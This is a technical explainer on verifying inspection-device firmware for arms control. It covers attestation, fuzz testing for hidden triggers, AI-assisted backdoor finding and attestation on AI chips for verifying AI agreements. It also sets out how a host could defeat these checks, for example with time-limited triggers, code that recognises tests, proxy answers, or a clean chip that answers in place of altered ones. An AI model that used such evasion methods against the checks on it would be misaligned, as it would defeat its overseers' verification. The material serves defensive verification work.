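Substituting clean bytes for altered ones takes extra time, which the inspector can try to detect. In software-based attestation, the inspector checks that a device with no special security hardware produces the correct answer within a set time. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* names two well-known schemes, SWATT and Pioneer. In both, the device computes the answer with a program that reads memory in a pseudorandom order and combines the values into a checksum, which serves the same purpose as a hash.

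If the program read the memory from beginning to end, altered firmware could switch to the clean bytes once and lose almost no time. When the challenge sets an unpredictable order, the altered firmware has to check every address before reading it.

Suppose each read takes 20 clock cycles on the Hash Box's processor and the altered firmware's address check adds three. For 100 million reads, the agreed firmware would take 41.7 seconds and the altered firmware 47.9 seconds, a difference an inspector could measure with a stopwatch.

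The method depends on assumptions that are hard to guarantee. *ASSURED* (2018) lists two: that the device takes a consistent time, and that nobody can write a faster or smaller checksum program. In the example, a host that saved three cycles per read could hide the switch without any delay. According to *Remote Attestation* (2021), these schemes also assume that the device gets no help from other devices and cannot run parts of the calculation in parallel. *Attestation Waves* describes a proxy attack, in which the device passes the challenge to another machine and returns that machine's answer in time.

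Much of the criticism of the method in computer security concerns devices on a network. *ASSURED* says it is unsuitable for use over the internet, where delays vary too much, and *Remote Attestation* requires a direct connection between the device and the party checking it. Network delays aren't a problem for an inspector who stands next to the detector.

The host's control of the hardware is a much bigger obstacle. If the host raises the processor's clock speed from 48 to 55.2 MHz, the altered firmware in the example also finishes in 41.7 seconds. A second processor inside the case could compute the answer from a clean copy of the firmware. A chip with the same markings but more memory would defeat both the memory filling and the time limit. Software-based attestation is therefore of little use against someone who built the device, though it is useful against someone who could change only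 the contents of the memory.

Some researchers have instead tried to monitor the processor from outside by measuring its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Those measurements are harder to fake than a displayed number, but a host would probably not want such equipment near a detector that handles secret data. Another option is a chip with a protected signing key, like the one that signs the software hash on a voting machine in VotingWorks' *Signed Hash Validation*. The inspector would then have to trust that chip.

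### Loading the firmware on the day

The inspector can also overwrite the device's firmware. Both sides bring the golden copy, confirm that their hashes match, and load it into the detector shortly before the measurement. This should remove any altered firmware that the host installed earlier.

The weak point is the loader, a small program in the device that receives the new firmware and writes it to memory. A corrupt loader could keep the old firmware and report success, or add a few instructions to the new one. To guard against this, the inspector could first fill the entire program memory with fresh random data and have the device send it all back. If a microcontroller with 128 kB of program memory correctly returns 128 kB of random data, that memory has no room for anything else. The inspector then loads the golden copy. This method does not remove a loader held in separate memory, and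 it assumes that the chip has no more memory than its data sheet lists.

This procedure also concerns the host, because new firmware invalidates the host's certification unless the host has reviewed the same file and can confirm that nothing else was loaded.

Sandia has designed an information barrier that builds on the Trusted Radiation Identification System, whose "red side" processes the secret measurement and whose "black side" shows only the permitted result. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, in which the host supplies the red side's hardware and the inspector supplies its firmware. The host and the inspector also each bring their own black side, so neither has to trust the other's display.

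This arrangement benefits the host because the secret spectrum stays inside hardware that the host built and will keep. The inspector knows which program should be processing the spectrum and can read the result on trusted equipment.

Both sides still face risks. The host's is that firmware from the inspector might leak secrets along with the permitted answer. A yes or no reveals one bit, but if the inspector's black side could distinguish 1,024 possible arrival times, the timing of the message would reveal another ten bits. In Tolk's simpler example, a short counting time would indicate a stronger radiation source. To guard against such leaks, the host can review the firmware's source code, rebuild the firmware from it, and design the hardware to release every result at a fixed time.

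The host's hardware might not carry out the firmware faithfully. It could contain a second circuit that overrides the answer, or feed the red side counts from a stored spectrum instead of the object in front of the detector. Even carefully checked firmware cannot rule this out, so the inspector still needs to examine sample hardware. Supplying the hardware and firmware separately makes that easier in one respect, because a blank circuit board has not yet measured anything secret.

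In an earlier paper on the project, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023), Brotz, Polack and colleagues explain that they chose an FPGA because it can do the necessary processing without many of the extra functions of a microprocessor. The same hardware could serve several kinds of measurement, so the two sides would not need to work out new authentication and certification procedures for each one. They could also reuse parts of the firmware, such as the code that processes signals from the sensor.

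That argument is reasonable for a family of complex instruments but weaker for the yes-or-no detector, which probably doesn't need an FPGA. Using a reprogrammable device also makes it more important to check the firmware on the day of the inspection, because anyone who can reprogram the device can load the wrong firmware.

### The demonstration at Y-12

In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States tried out inspector-supplied equipment at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a working weapons site in Tennessee. The four countries make up the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which was founded in 2015, according to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024). This exercise, the partnership's Data Authentication Demonstration, used a hypothetical scenario with constraints meant to represent those of a real disarmament inspection.

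One of the other three countries gave Y-12 a wired version of Sandia's Chain of Custody Item Monitor, a device that helps inspectors keep track of an item between visits. The partners wanted to see whether the plant could certify an inspector's equipment under its own requirements, and how its procedures would affect the inspector's ability to authenticate the data.

The monitor's design shows why the two aims conflict. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) explains that the monitor signs all its data with a private key and numbers its messages, so that nobody can alter or remove one unnoticed. If someone opens the case, the monitor destroys the key. So if the host opens the monitor to certify it, the monitor can no longer sign as the same device. The host could examine the monitor before the inspector creates the key, but the host would then have had it alone, which makes it host-provided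 by Brotz's definition. The signatures would still prove which device sent the data, but not that its firmware could be trusted.

The two sides can limit the damage by having the host examine the monitor first. They then load the agreed firmware together, the inspector creates the key, and they close the case. If the host later insists on another private examination, they have to start again. Alternatively, the host can open randomly chosen spare units, as Hughes suggested for the camera equipment, and leave the unit in use untouched. The inspector can then remain confident in that unit after certification, but the host has only a statistical assurance about it. The host may well refuse, since MacArthur and colleagues observe that hosts want total confidence in certification, while inspectors usually settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication.

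The Quad's later exercise at Sandia, with about 40 participants, dealt with continuous monitoring of a site. Monitoring equipment may stay in the host's facility for months between visits, so a memory check at installation provides little evidence of what firmware is in the device several months later. The inspector could send a new challenge number every day, but the answers would come from hardware that only the host has had access to since the last visit.

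## Testing the running device for hidden triggers

Inspectors can also test a running detector by having it measure something and checking the result. This tests the hardware and firmware together and needs no source code, compiler or hash. In an ordinary functional test, the inspector presents a matching object and then a different one, and expects green for the first and red for the second. The two sides usually agree on the procedure in advance, so the host knows which conditions the trigger has to avoid. The host can easily avoid them, for example by setting the trigger for a particular minute of the year, because an afternoon of testing covers only about 240 of the year's 525,600 minutes.

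Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the University of Wisconsin have tried to make the test conditions unpredictable.

### Random settings before and after

In fuzz testing, which dates from the late 1980s, testers feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. A well-made hidden switch does not cause a crash, so testers need another way to recognise a wrong answer. They can use differential testing, in which they give the same input to two versions of a program and compare the outputs. Vavrek and colleagues combined the two methods to test a radiation detector, comparing its outputs before and after the host has had it.

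1. The inspector chooses random settings, measures a radioactive source with each, and keeps the settings and the spectra secret.
2. The host takes the detector away for certification and may alter it.
3. The two sides make the treaty measurement.
4. The host returns the detector.
5. The inspector repeats the first set of measurements with the same settings and compares each new spectrum with the old one.

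The settings must be secret for the same reason as the Hash Box's challenge numbers, because altered firmware with access to them could return stored spectra. The host must also be unable to restore the original software between the third and fourth steps. Hidden code could erase itself after the inspection, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest running the second sequence before the treaty measurement, either instead of or in addition to running it afterward.

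They compare each pair of spectra with a reduced chi-squared statistic. This is the same statistic as the yes-or-no detector's D, with the earlier spectrum as the reference. A channel with no counts in either spectrum is defined to add zero, which avoids the undefined division that many contest entries exploited.

With 1,024 well-filled channels, counting noise typically moves D about 0.04 from its expected value of 1, so noise alone would almost never push it above 1.2. The alarm threshold has to be higher than 1.2 because real detectors drift.

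### Two alterations in the laboratory

The demonstration measured gamma rays from caesium-137 with a 4-inch cube of sodium iodide, which flashes when it absorbs a gamma ray. A photomultiplier tube turned the flashes into electrical pulses, and a small Linux computer recorded them. Each sequence had 100 measurements of 30 seconds.

The first alteration duplicated 10% of the counts, chosen at random, between 2 and 3 pm. A host could use it to remove and keep 10% of a weapon's material. The researchers replaced functions in a library that the recording program loads, leaving the program itself unchanged. For the test, they varied the electronics' gain and pulse width settings and set the clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm.

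All 100 values of D from the unaltered detector stayed below the threshold of 2, while 38 from the altered detector exceeded it. About a third of the random times should fall within the one-hour window, and 38 is consistent with that, given chance variation.

The second alteration added up the counts and, if the total differed from the expected one, duplicated or dropped counts to reduce the difference. Changing the gain and pulse width alters the total even when nobody has touched the source, so the hidden code acted during the test and distorted genuine data. In one measurement it removed 56% of the counts. At a threshold of 4, the alteration set off 70 alarms in 100 comparisons.

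The figures of 38 and 70 come from the 2024 preprint. Vavrek and colleagues published the study in *Science & Global Security* in December 2025 and again reported that the method detected two types of tampering.

The one false alarm came in the second experiment, when the first comparison on the unaltered detector gave an unusually high D, possibly because the detector had only just started up. Warming up the detector in the same way before every test and every inspection would be safer than ignoring the first measurement of every sequence. If inspectors ignored it, a host could make the switch act only on the first measurement after the power comes on, without being detected.

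Temperature is a more general problem. It affects how strongly a photomultiplier amplifies the signal, which stretches or squeezes the spectrum so that the peaks no longer line up. Vavrek and colleagues think this drift is why they needed a threshold of 4 in the second experiment, although they ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours. In a real inspection, the two sequences could be weeks apart and in different countries. They suggest detectors made of more stable materials, such as cadmium zinc telluride. Automatic correction of the drift would also help but would add components that the host could attack.

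A higher threshold makes small alterations harder to detect. If hidden code adds a fraction f to every channel, D rises by about f² × p / (2 + f), where p is the average count per channel. To raise D from 1 to 2, a 10% addition requires p to be 210, and a 1% addition requires p to be 20,100. If the 10% addition takes 30 seconds to detect, the 1% addition would take about 48 minutes.

The inspector should therefore compare the total counts too. With an average of 210 counts per channel, a 1% addition adds about 2,150 counts, more than three times the typical random difference between two totals. But a host that changed the shape of the spectrum while keeping the total constant would pass that check.

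Differential fuzz testing detects changes between sequences, so it depends on a clean baseline. If a corrupt compiler had inserted the switch before the first sequence, the switch would act in both sequences and the spectra would match. The inspector can partly compensate by looking for patterns within one sequence, since measurements with similar settings should give similar counts whatever time the clock shows.

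### Comparison with another detector

The baseline also limits which tests the inspector can run later. If someone thinks of a new kind of trigger after the host has had the detector, the inspector has no earlier measurements to compare with, and detectors already in use may have no baseline at all. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) compares an altered detector with a different unit, which represents a golden copy that never leaves the inspector's laboratory.

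Li and colleagues used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one made in 1985 or earlier. The detectors differed in how sharply they showed a peak, and each needed its own voltage. The researchers therefore calibrated each one with europium-154, whose gamma-ray energies are known, and converted all the spectra to a common energy scale. They then ran every detector through the same 100 random settings. The alteration was active one day in seven, when it duplicated each count with a probability of 50%.

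Most pairs of unaltered detectors gave values of D between about 3 and 15, so a fixed threshold of 2 or 4 would have raised constant false alarms. The normal value varied with the pulse width. When D was plotted against pulse width, the unaltered measurements formed a curve and the altered ones lay clearly above it, but the two groups were hard to tell apart when plotted in order of measurement. The method worked on detectors from different manufacturers, and a detector with blurrier peaks could serve as the reference for one with sharper peaks.

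This result is useful, but the alteration was large. By the formula above, a 50% addition raises D 21 times as much as the 10% addition in the earlier experiment, and Li and colleagues have not yet measured how well the method detects smaller alterations. They also identified the altered measurements by eye and note that accidental damage might look the same. Treaty partners would need a numerical rule, because a host is unlikely to accept an accusation based on how a graph looks.

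### The odds of hitting a trigger

If each random test has probability q of setting off the trigger, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − q)ᴺ. The table assumes that the hidden code checks its condition once, at the start of each measurement.

| Trigger | Share of tests that hit it | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour in a three-hour range | 1 in 3 | Practically zero | 8 |
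| One day in a week | 1 in 7 | 1 in 5 million | 20 |
| One minute in three hours | 1 in 180 | 57% | 538 |
| One minute in a week | 1 in 10,080 | 99% | 30,196 |
| A secret 32-bit code | 1 in 4.3 billion | Almost certain | 12.9 billion |
| Plutonium, when the test source is caesium | None | Certain | No number is enough |

At 30 seconds each, 538 tests take about four and a half hours, 30,196 take ten and a half days, and testing for the secret code would take about 12,000 years.

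A host can also combine conditions. If the switch acts only during one hour in three and only when the gain is within a particular 1% of its range, one test in 300 will trigger it on average, and 100 tests will all miss it 72% of the time.

The trigger has to work during the inspection, so it makes sense to concentrate the tests on the settings and times that the inspection will use. If the measurement will take place within a known ten-minute period, 100 tests with the clock set to random times in that period have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of all missing a trigger that is active for one minute.

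Hidden code may also be able to recognise a test. A clock that jumps back and forth and a hundred measurements of the same source are both strong clues. Vavrek and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Changing the clock would not affect code that counts how often someone has switched on the detector.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing with standard uranium or plutonium sources to set off a trigger that responds to weapons material, although these sources are harder to handle than caesium. A host could still choose a trigger that depends on something only its fake contains, such as a faint peak from an added isotope. Random tests with the inspector's own sources would never reproduce that feature.

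### Devices that answer only yes or no

In these experiments the researchers could see every spectrum, but an inspector using the yes-or-no detector sees only a light. Each test therefore gives the inspector one bit of information instead of 1,024 counts.

If hidden code always turned the light green, the inspector would notice if it was active while they measured the wrong object. A subtler alteration might go unnoticed. For example, if the wrong object has a D of 40 and the hidden code reduces it to 20, the light is red in both cases, so only an object with a D close to the limit of 1.2 would reveal the change.

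Vavrek and colleagues accept that fuzz testing may have limited use with information barriers, which typically output one to six bits. Warhead measurement systems also tend to have few adjustable settings, for security reasons, so the inspector has little to randomise.

The designers could add a test mode that shows the full spectrum of a harmless source, but selecting that mode would signal to any hidden code that a test was under way. A better option is to test randomly chosen spare copies in the inspector's laboratory, where analysts can read the spectrum inside the device. Running different sequences on several copies at the same time covers more settings.

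### Fuzzing the firmware in an emulator

An emulator, a program that imitates a processor, lets the inspector run the detector's firmware on an ordinary computer with simulated spectra and clock times. The inspector can read D and every other value in memory, and the tests use no warhead data. If the emulator runs 1,000 tests a second, the 30,196 tests for a one-minute trigger in a week take half a minute. These tests do not cover the hardware, and they apply to the device only if its memory holds the same firmware.

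The inspector can also write a separate program from the agreed requirements and compare its results with the device's on the same spectra. Åkesson's winning contest entry would have failed this comparison quickly, because it misread the spectra every time it ran.

Random inputs are still unlikely to hit a secret code. Coverage-guided fuzzers improve the odds by recording which parts of the program each input reaches and trying variations on any input that reaches a new part. Some fuzzers also split the check of a 4-byte code into four checks of one byte each. Each correct byte then leads to a new part of the program, so finding the whole code takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses instead of 4.3 billion. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes a US-funded project to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to the executables of arms control monitoring equipment.

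Evidence on how well this finds backdoors comes from ordinary software. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works on executables without source code. The tool spends a minute collecting typical inputs, then generates new ones for hours. For each new input, it finds the typical input that ran the most similar code and compares the program's requests to the operating system in the two runs. In one test, an altered copy of sudo accepted an extra password. Every wrong password should produce an error message, so one that launched a command stood out.

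Kokkonis and colleagues tried the tool on 17 backdoors, seven of them from real attacks or commercial routers. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. It found each of the 17 at least once, but found the one in a Belkin router only after the researchers supplied more suitable starting inputs. People had to check an average of seven suspicious inputs per program, which took about two minutes each. The tool recognised the backdoor every time the fuzzer hit the trigger, and the 24 failed runs were those in which the fuzzer never did.

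The XZ Utils backdoor was left out because only the holder of the attacker's private key could activate it. The fuzzer gets no feedback when its guess at a digital signature is partly correct, so splitting the check into single bytes does not help.

The tool would need changes to test the yes-or-no detector, because it handles only Linux programs for PC processors, and the detector ideally has no operating system to send requests to. The inspector could compare the signals that the firmware sends to the lights instead of requests.

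After a long run, coverage records also show which instructions never ran. Code behind an unguessable key would be among them, and in such a small program the inspector could ask the host to explain or remove every unused instruction.

### Reading the machine code

Analysts can also study the executable without running it. A disassembler translates the bytes into a list of instructions fairly easily. A decompiler then reconstructs something like C, but much less successfully, because compilation has removed the names of functions and variables and may have merged functions, unrolled loops and reordered instructions.

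The green light is a sensible place to start with the yes-or-no detector. On many microcontrollers, a program turns on a light by writing to a particular memory address. Analysts can search for every instruction that writes to that address and work backwards to find the conditions under which each one runs. They can do the same for every instruction that reads the clock. An attacker can defeat a simple search by having the program calculate the address as it runs, but analysts would then need an explanation for why such a simple program calculates an address.

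Analysts could read all of the code if the program is about as big as the Hash Box's, which takes up 32 kB, or at most 16,384 two-byte instructions. One person reading one instruction a minute would finish in about seven weeks.

An independent build reduces that work. The inspector compiles the agreed source code with a different compiler, and software matches the functions in the two executables by features such as their constants, their branches and the functions they call. Most functions should have a counterpart, so analysts can concentrate on code that appears only in the host's version, such as an extra branch before the instruction that turns on the green light. Harmless differences between compilers will produce many partial matches, so the comparison is mainly useful for deciding where to look first. Like DDC, the comparison misses a switch in the source code.

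### AI analysis of executables

AI models can operate disassemblers and decompilers themselves. In BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma, AI agents search for backdoors hidden in open-source network programs without access to the source code. In most tasks, the agent has to give the address of the function containing the backdoor (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*). The researchers made no great effort to disguise the backdoors, and say a skilled analyst could find them fairly easily.

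The best results rose quickly over about a year, according to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*.

| Model | Released | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting | December 2025 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 49% |

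Grabowski and colleagues found false alarms in 28% of tests on clean programs across all the models, but the rate varied widely among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a 17% false alarm rate, while GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms.

The second result is much better for an inspector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a backdoor. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 49 of those and 153 clean ones, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong. GPT-5.2 Codex would flag 46 programs, all of them backdoored. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the 0% false-alarm rate is based on a few clean programs. Even a model that wrongly flags 10% of clean programs would have about a 4% chance of flagging none in a sample of 30.

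A detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss most backdoors. In Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, which gives results for one clean program, GPT-5 never raised a false alarm but found only 2% of the backdoors in the benchmark.

In one web server, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor that ran commands sent in an undocumented part of a web request. It found that a library used a function for running commands, traced which code called it, and decompiled that code. In another program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and identified that it ran a command, but treated this as a normal feature without checking where the command came from.

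Running a model several times may not correct such a mistake, because a model that labels a piece of code normal may well do so every time. If each run had an independent 49% chance of success, three runs would find 87% of backdoors. Each extra run also brings another chance of a false alarm. At 17% per run, three independent runs have a 43% chance of producing at least one. Using different models should help more than rerunning the same one.

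The result was encouraging on the task closest to the detector's date trigger, which was to identify which of several executables contained a time-triggered backdoor. Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* reports that the model succeeded in every run, in about seven minutes and for less than a dollar. The task resembles comparing the host's build with an independent one.

AI analysis also works on a large scale. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that on one day in October 2025, the file-scanning service VirusTotal had an AI system read 9,981 new Apple executables. The system found several malicious programs that no antivirus product had detected, and helped identify 30 files that antivirus products had wrongly flagged. The experiment gives no hit rate, because nobody knows how many malicious files the system missed, and the ones it found were ordinary malware,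 not hidden switches.

The benchmark results probably understate what AI can do now, because much stronger models have come out since the ones in the table. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that two of these newer models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, were already close to the maximum score on many cybersecurity benchmarks. False alarms remained a concern, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that outsiders did not know how often Mythos flagged sound code. Security companies that tried the new models got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). These reports concern accidental flaws, not planted ones.

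The detector's firmware should be an easier target than the programs in the benchmark. At 32 kB, it would be over a thousand times smaller than a 40 MB executable, so a model could examine every function instead of guessing where to look. The inspector can also check any alarm in the emulator. If a model flags code that turns on the green light at a certain date, the inspector can set the simulated clock to that date and see whether the light comes on. This makes false alarms easy to dismiss before an inspection, but there is no equivalent check for a backdoor that every model has missed.

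## How an AI chip reports which firmware it runs

An inspector can read out, rebuild and test the firmware of one small yes-or-no detector. A large AI data centre has thousands of chips, each with far more firmware than that detector, so some proposals for verifying AI agreements would have the chips report on themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to check which models, data and code a state uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that would prove their approximate location, or run only code that both sides have approved.

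The chip then becomes an inspection device that one party made and another holds. American inspectors checking a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA chips would rely on devices made by a company from their own country, while Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would rely on devices made by the host's industry. Baker and colleagues give untrusted suppliers as an example of the severe security challenges this approach faces.

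An attestation is a chip's signed report of which firmware it has loaded. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The root of trust is the part of the chip that starts first, measures what loads next and protects the private key.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A chip starts in stages. The first code it runs is in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. That code loads a second piece of firmware and passes control to it, the second loads a third, and so on. Each stage can do two things before it passes control to the next.

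In secure boot, the chip checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and doesn't run it if the signature is missing or wrong. This keeps out unapproved firmware but gives an outsider no evidence of which version is running. Measured boot provides that evidence by hashing the next piece of firmware and adding the hash to a protected record, which the chip later signs. Measured boot doesn't stop any firmware from running, and most modern designs use both methods.

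The record is useful because each stage records the hash of the next stage before running it. Altered firmware could misreport whatever it loads afterwards, but its own hash has already been recorded.

| Firmware that the host tries to load | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| The current signed release | Runs it | The hash matches the published one |
| An older signed release with a known flaw | Runs it, unless the chip enforces a minimum version | The hash shows which release it is |
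| An altered copy with no valid signature | Refuses it | The hash matches no published one |
| A special version that the manufacturer signed for the host | Runs it | The hash matches no published one, unless the manufacturer publishes it |
| The current signed release, with a hidden switch that nobody has noticed | Runs it | The hash matches the published one |

### Caliptra's boot sequence

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into larger chips, where it should take up less than a square millimetre. Microsoft established it in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. The specification of version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers the whole design, and CHIPS Alliance describes the boot code in a separate document. The main steps are:

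1. The boot code in ROM tests its own cryptographic functions. It then reads a secret number, unique to the chip, from fuses (a kind of memory that accepts data only once). It derives the chip's identity keys from this number and erases its working copy.
2. It receives a firmware package and hashes the list of the manufacturer's public keys inside. If the result differs from a hash in the fuses, the boot fails. It also rejects any key that the manufacturer has revoked.
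3. It checks two sets of signatures on the package's header, one from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner.
4. It checks the firmware's hashes. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains the hash of each of the two pieces of firmware, so signatures on one short header protect the whole package.
5. It compares the firmware's security version with a counter in the fuses and refuses anything older.
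6. It records the hash of the first piece of firmware, along with settings such as whether debugging is switched on.
7. It derives a new key for the first piece, signs a certificate for that key, erases the key it signed with, and passes control. The first piece then does much the same for the second.
8. When a challenge number arrives, the running firmware signs it and returns the signature with the certificates.

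The seventh step links the keys to the firmware. Slightly simplified, the calculation is:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, recorded measurements)

HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret, so nobody without the secret can compute the result. If the host loads altered firmware, the next secret changes, and so does the key derived from it. The altered firmware can sign anything with its own key, but the certificate for that key contains the altered firmware's hash. It can't issue itself a certificate with a different hash, because the boot code has already erased the key needed to sign one.

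Caliptra measures its own firmware. In one of its two operating modes, the other parts of the chip hash their own firmware and send the hashes to Caliptra, which stores them. CHIPS Alliance's table of threats lists false measurements from the surrounding chip but gives no countermeasure for them. This matters for an AI agreement because the firmware that controls the AI computation is in the surrounding chip.

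### Recording updates

Data centres often update firmware without restarting the machine, so a chip may have run a bad version earlier in the day. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative record as well as a current one. After each update it calculates:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the new firmware)

The specification gives an example with three versions, A, B and C, of which B is known to be bad. The toy hash from the build-date example (multiply by 31, add, keep the last four digits) shows how the record reveals B. Suppose A, B and C hash to 2417, 5830 and 7162, and the record starts at 0 when the power comes on.

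| Versions run since the power came on | Current record | Cumulative record |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 7162 | 2089 |
| A, then B, then C | 7162 | 0629 |

The chip also supplies a log of the updates, which needs no separate protection because the inspector checks it against the signed record. If the host deletes B from the log, the inspector calculates 2089, which doesn't match the signed 0629. While version B was running, it could have tampered with other measurements in memory, but it could not have erased itself from the signed record.

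But switching the power off clears the record. A host could run version B for a week, restart the chip with version A, and answer the next challenge with a record that shows only version A. Inspectors would need to send challenges often and at unpredictable times.

### The boot sequence of an NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA's data-centre chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Each contains several small processors that manage the rest of the chip, and NVIDIA keeps most of these processors' firmware secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together how the H100 GPU starts up. They intercepted messages between the chip and its driver, the program that controls it from the server's main processor, and also drew on patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

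1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip from the company Microchip checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor. That processor's own boot ROM checks the same firmware again.
2. The driver copies two pieces of firmware for the GPU System Processor into the server's ordinary memory, and tells the Foundation Security Processor where to find the first one.
3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first piece, verifies NVIDIA's signature and lets it run.
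4. The first piece copies the second into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GPU System Processor starts a third processor, SEC2, which appears to produce the attestation report.

The firmware in the second step comes with the driver, so it sits on a disk that the host controls. The signature checks are therefore essential. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that the hardware prevents changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

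It is unclear which processor performs the fifth step. NVIDIA's patents assign attestation to SEC2, but a talk by NVIDIA staff assigned it to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues think the choice of processor doesn't affect security, because both are inside the trusted part of the chip. An inspector would still want to know which one it is, because that determines which firmware has access to the signing key.

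The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attestation of a single GPU works the same way on the newer Blackwell chips, though the driver's code suggests the boot order can differ.

### From challenge to verdict

Attestation on these chips belongs to a feature called confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. The customer's software, or a service acting for the customer, is the verifier. In an inspection, the verifier would belong to the inspector. Gu and colleagues describe the checks on an H100:

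1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The first contains the public key for checking the report, and the chip's permanent identity key has signed it. The second vouches for the identity key. The other three lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself.
2. The verifier discards the root certificate it has received and uses its own copy, because a corrupt driver could supply a false one. It then checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
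3. The verifier sends a random challenge number and receives the report, which has room for 64 hashes of firmware and settings. It checks the signature on the report and confirms that the challenge number is the one it sent.
4. The report identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and checks their signatures too.
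5. The verifier compares each hash in the report with the reference values. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

The result is a list of fields, which in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the challenge number, whether secure boot is on, the debugging status, and whether the reference lists match the versions on the chip.

Unlike the Hash Box, an AI chip reports the same hashes whatever challenge number it receives. The number only shows that the signature is new. Without the number, the host could record a report while the approved firmware was running and replay it later.

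Intel (2026) offers a service that also checks H100 and B200 chips, so the verifier doesn't have to be NVIDIA's. But any verifier relies on NVIDIA's certificates, and NVIDIA normally supplies the reference values as well. An inspector should at least keep independent copies of the certificates, which NVIDIA publishes at a public web address, and of the reference values, so that nobody can change them without the inspector noticing.

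### What a good report proves

A report that passes every check proves only that someone or something with access to a manufacturer-certified private key signed these hashes after the inspector sent the challenge. NVIDIA says attestation proves that the GPU is genuine and is running authentic NVIDIA firmware, but that follows only if the key has never left the chip and the root of trust measured what it was supposed to measure.

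Even if both assumptions hold, the hashes only identify the firmware. They don't show that it matches any source code or that a compiler without a backdoor produced it. If a trusting-trust attack had put a hidden switch in NVIDIA's firmware, NVIDIA would sign that firmware and publish its hash, and every chip running it would pass the check.

The boot code in ROM is a particular weakness because it takes the first measurement, so nothing measures it. If its designers had made it record the approved hash regardless of what it loaded, the certificates and signatures would still be valid and the hash would still match the reference value. The same problem arises when the yes-or-no detector hashes its own memory. Attestation reduces the problem, because the inspector has to trust a short piece of permanent code instead of all the firmware, but someone still has to check that code and the circuits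 around it.

A report also covers only what the chip measured, at the time it was measured. If an attacker exploits a bug in approved firmware after the chip starts, the recorded hashes may not change. NVIDIA reduces this risk by blocking most outside access to the chip's control registers in confidential mode. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million positions in the registers' address space on an H100, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. They want NVIDIA to explain what those registers do and why they must stay accessible.

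Finally, the report identifies only the chip that answered, which may not be the chip doing the work. A host could keep one GPU with clean firmware to answer challenges and do the computing on GPUs with altered firmware. The inspector can make this harder by listing the identity of every chip in the building and requiring an answer from each.

### Who holds the keys

Attestation depends on several private keys, and a dishonest holder could do different things with each.

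| Key | Usual holder | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer; with Caliptra, the chip's owner has one too | Get altered firmware past secure boot, though its hash would still appear in the report |
| Certificate key | The manufacturer | Certify a key that isn't in any real chip, and use it to sign false reports |
| Reference-value key | The manufacturer | Publish the hash of altered firmware as if it were approved |
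| The chip's own key | The chip | Sign any hashes at all on behalf of that chip |

The manufacturer has most of the control. If it is in the host's country, the host's government may be able to force it to issue a false certificate, which the inspector would have little chance of noticing. If it is in the inspector's country, the host may fear that an update will contain hidden code.

Caliptra's double signature could help with the second problem. A chip can store a hash of the owner's public keys in fuses and then refuse any firmware that the owner hasn't also signed. Two states could adapt this so that the host and the inspector each held one key and neither could change the firmware alone.

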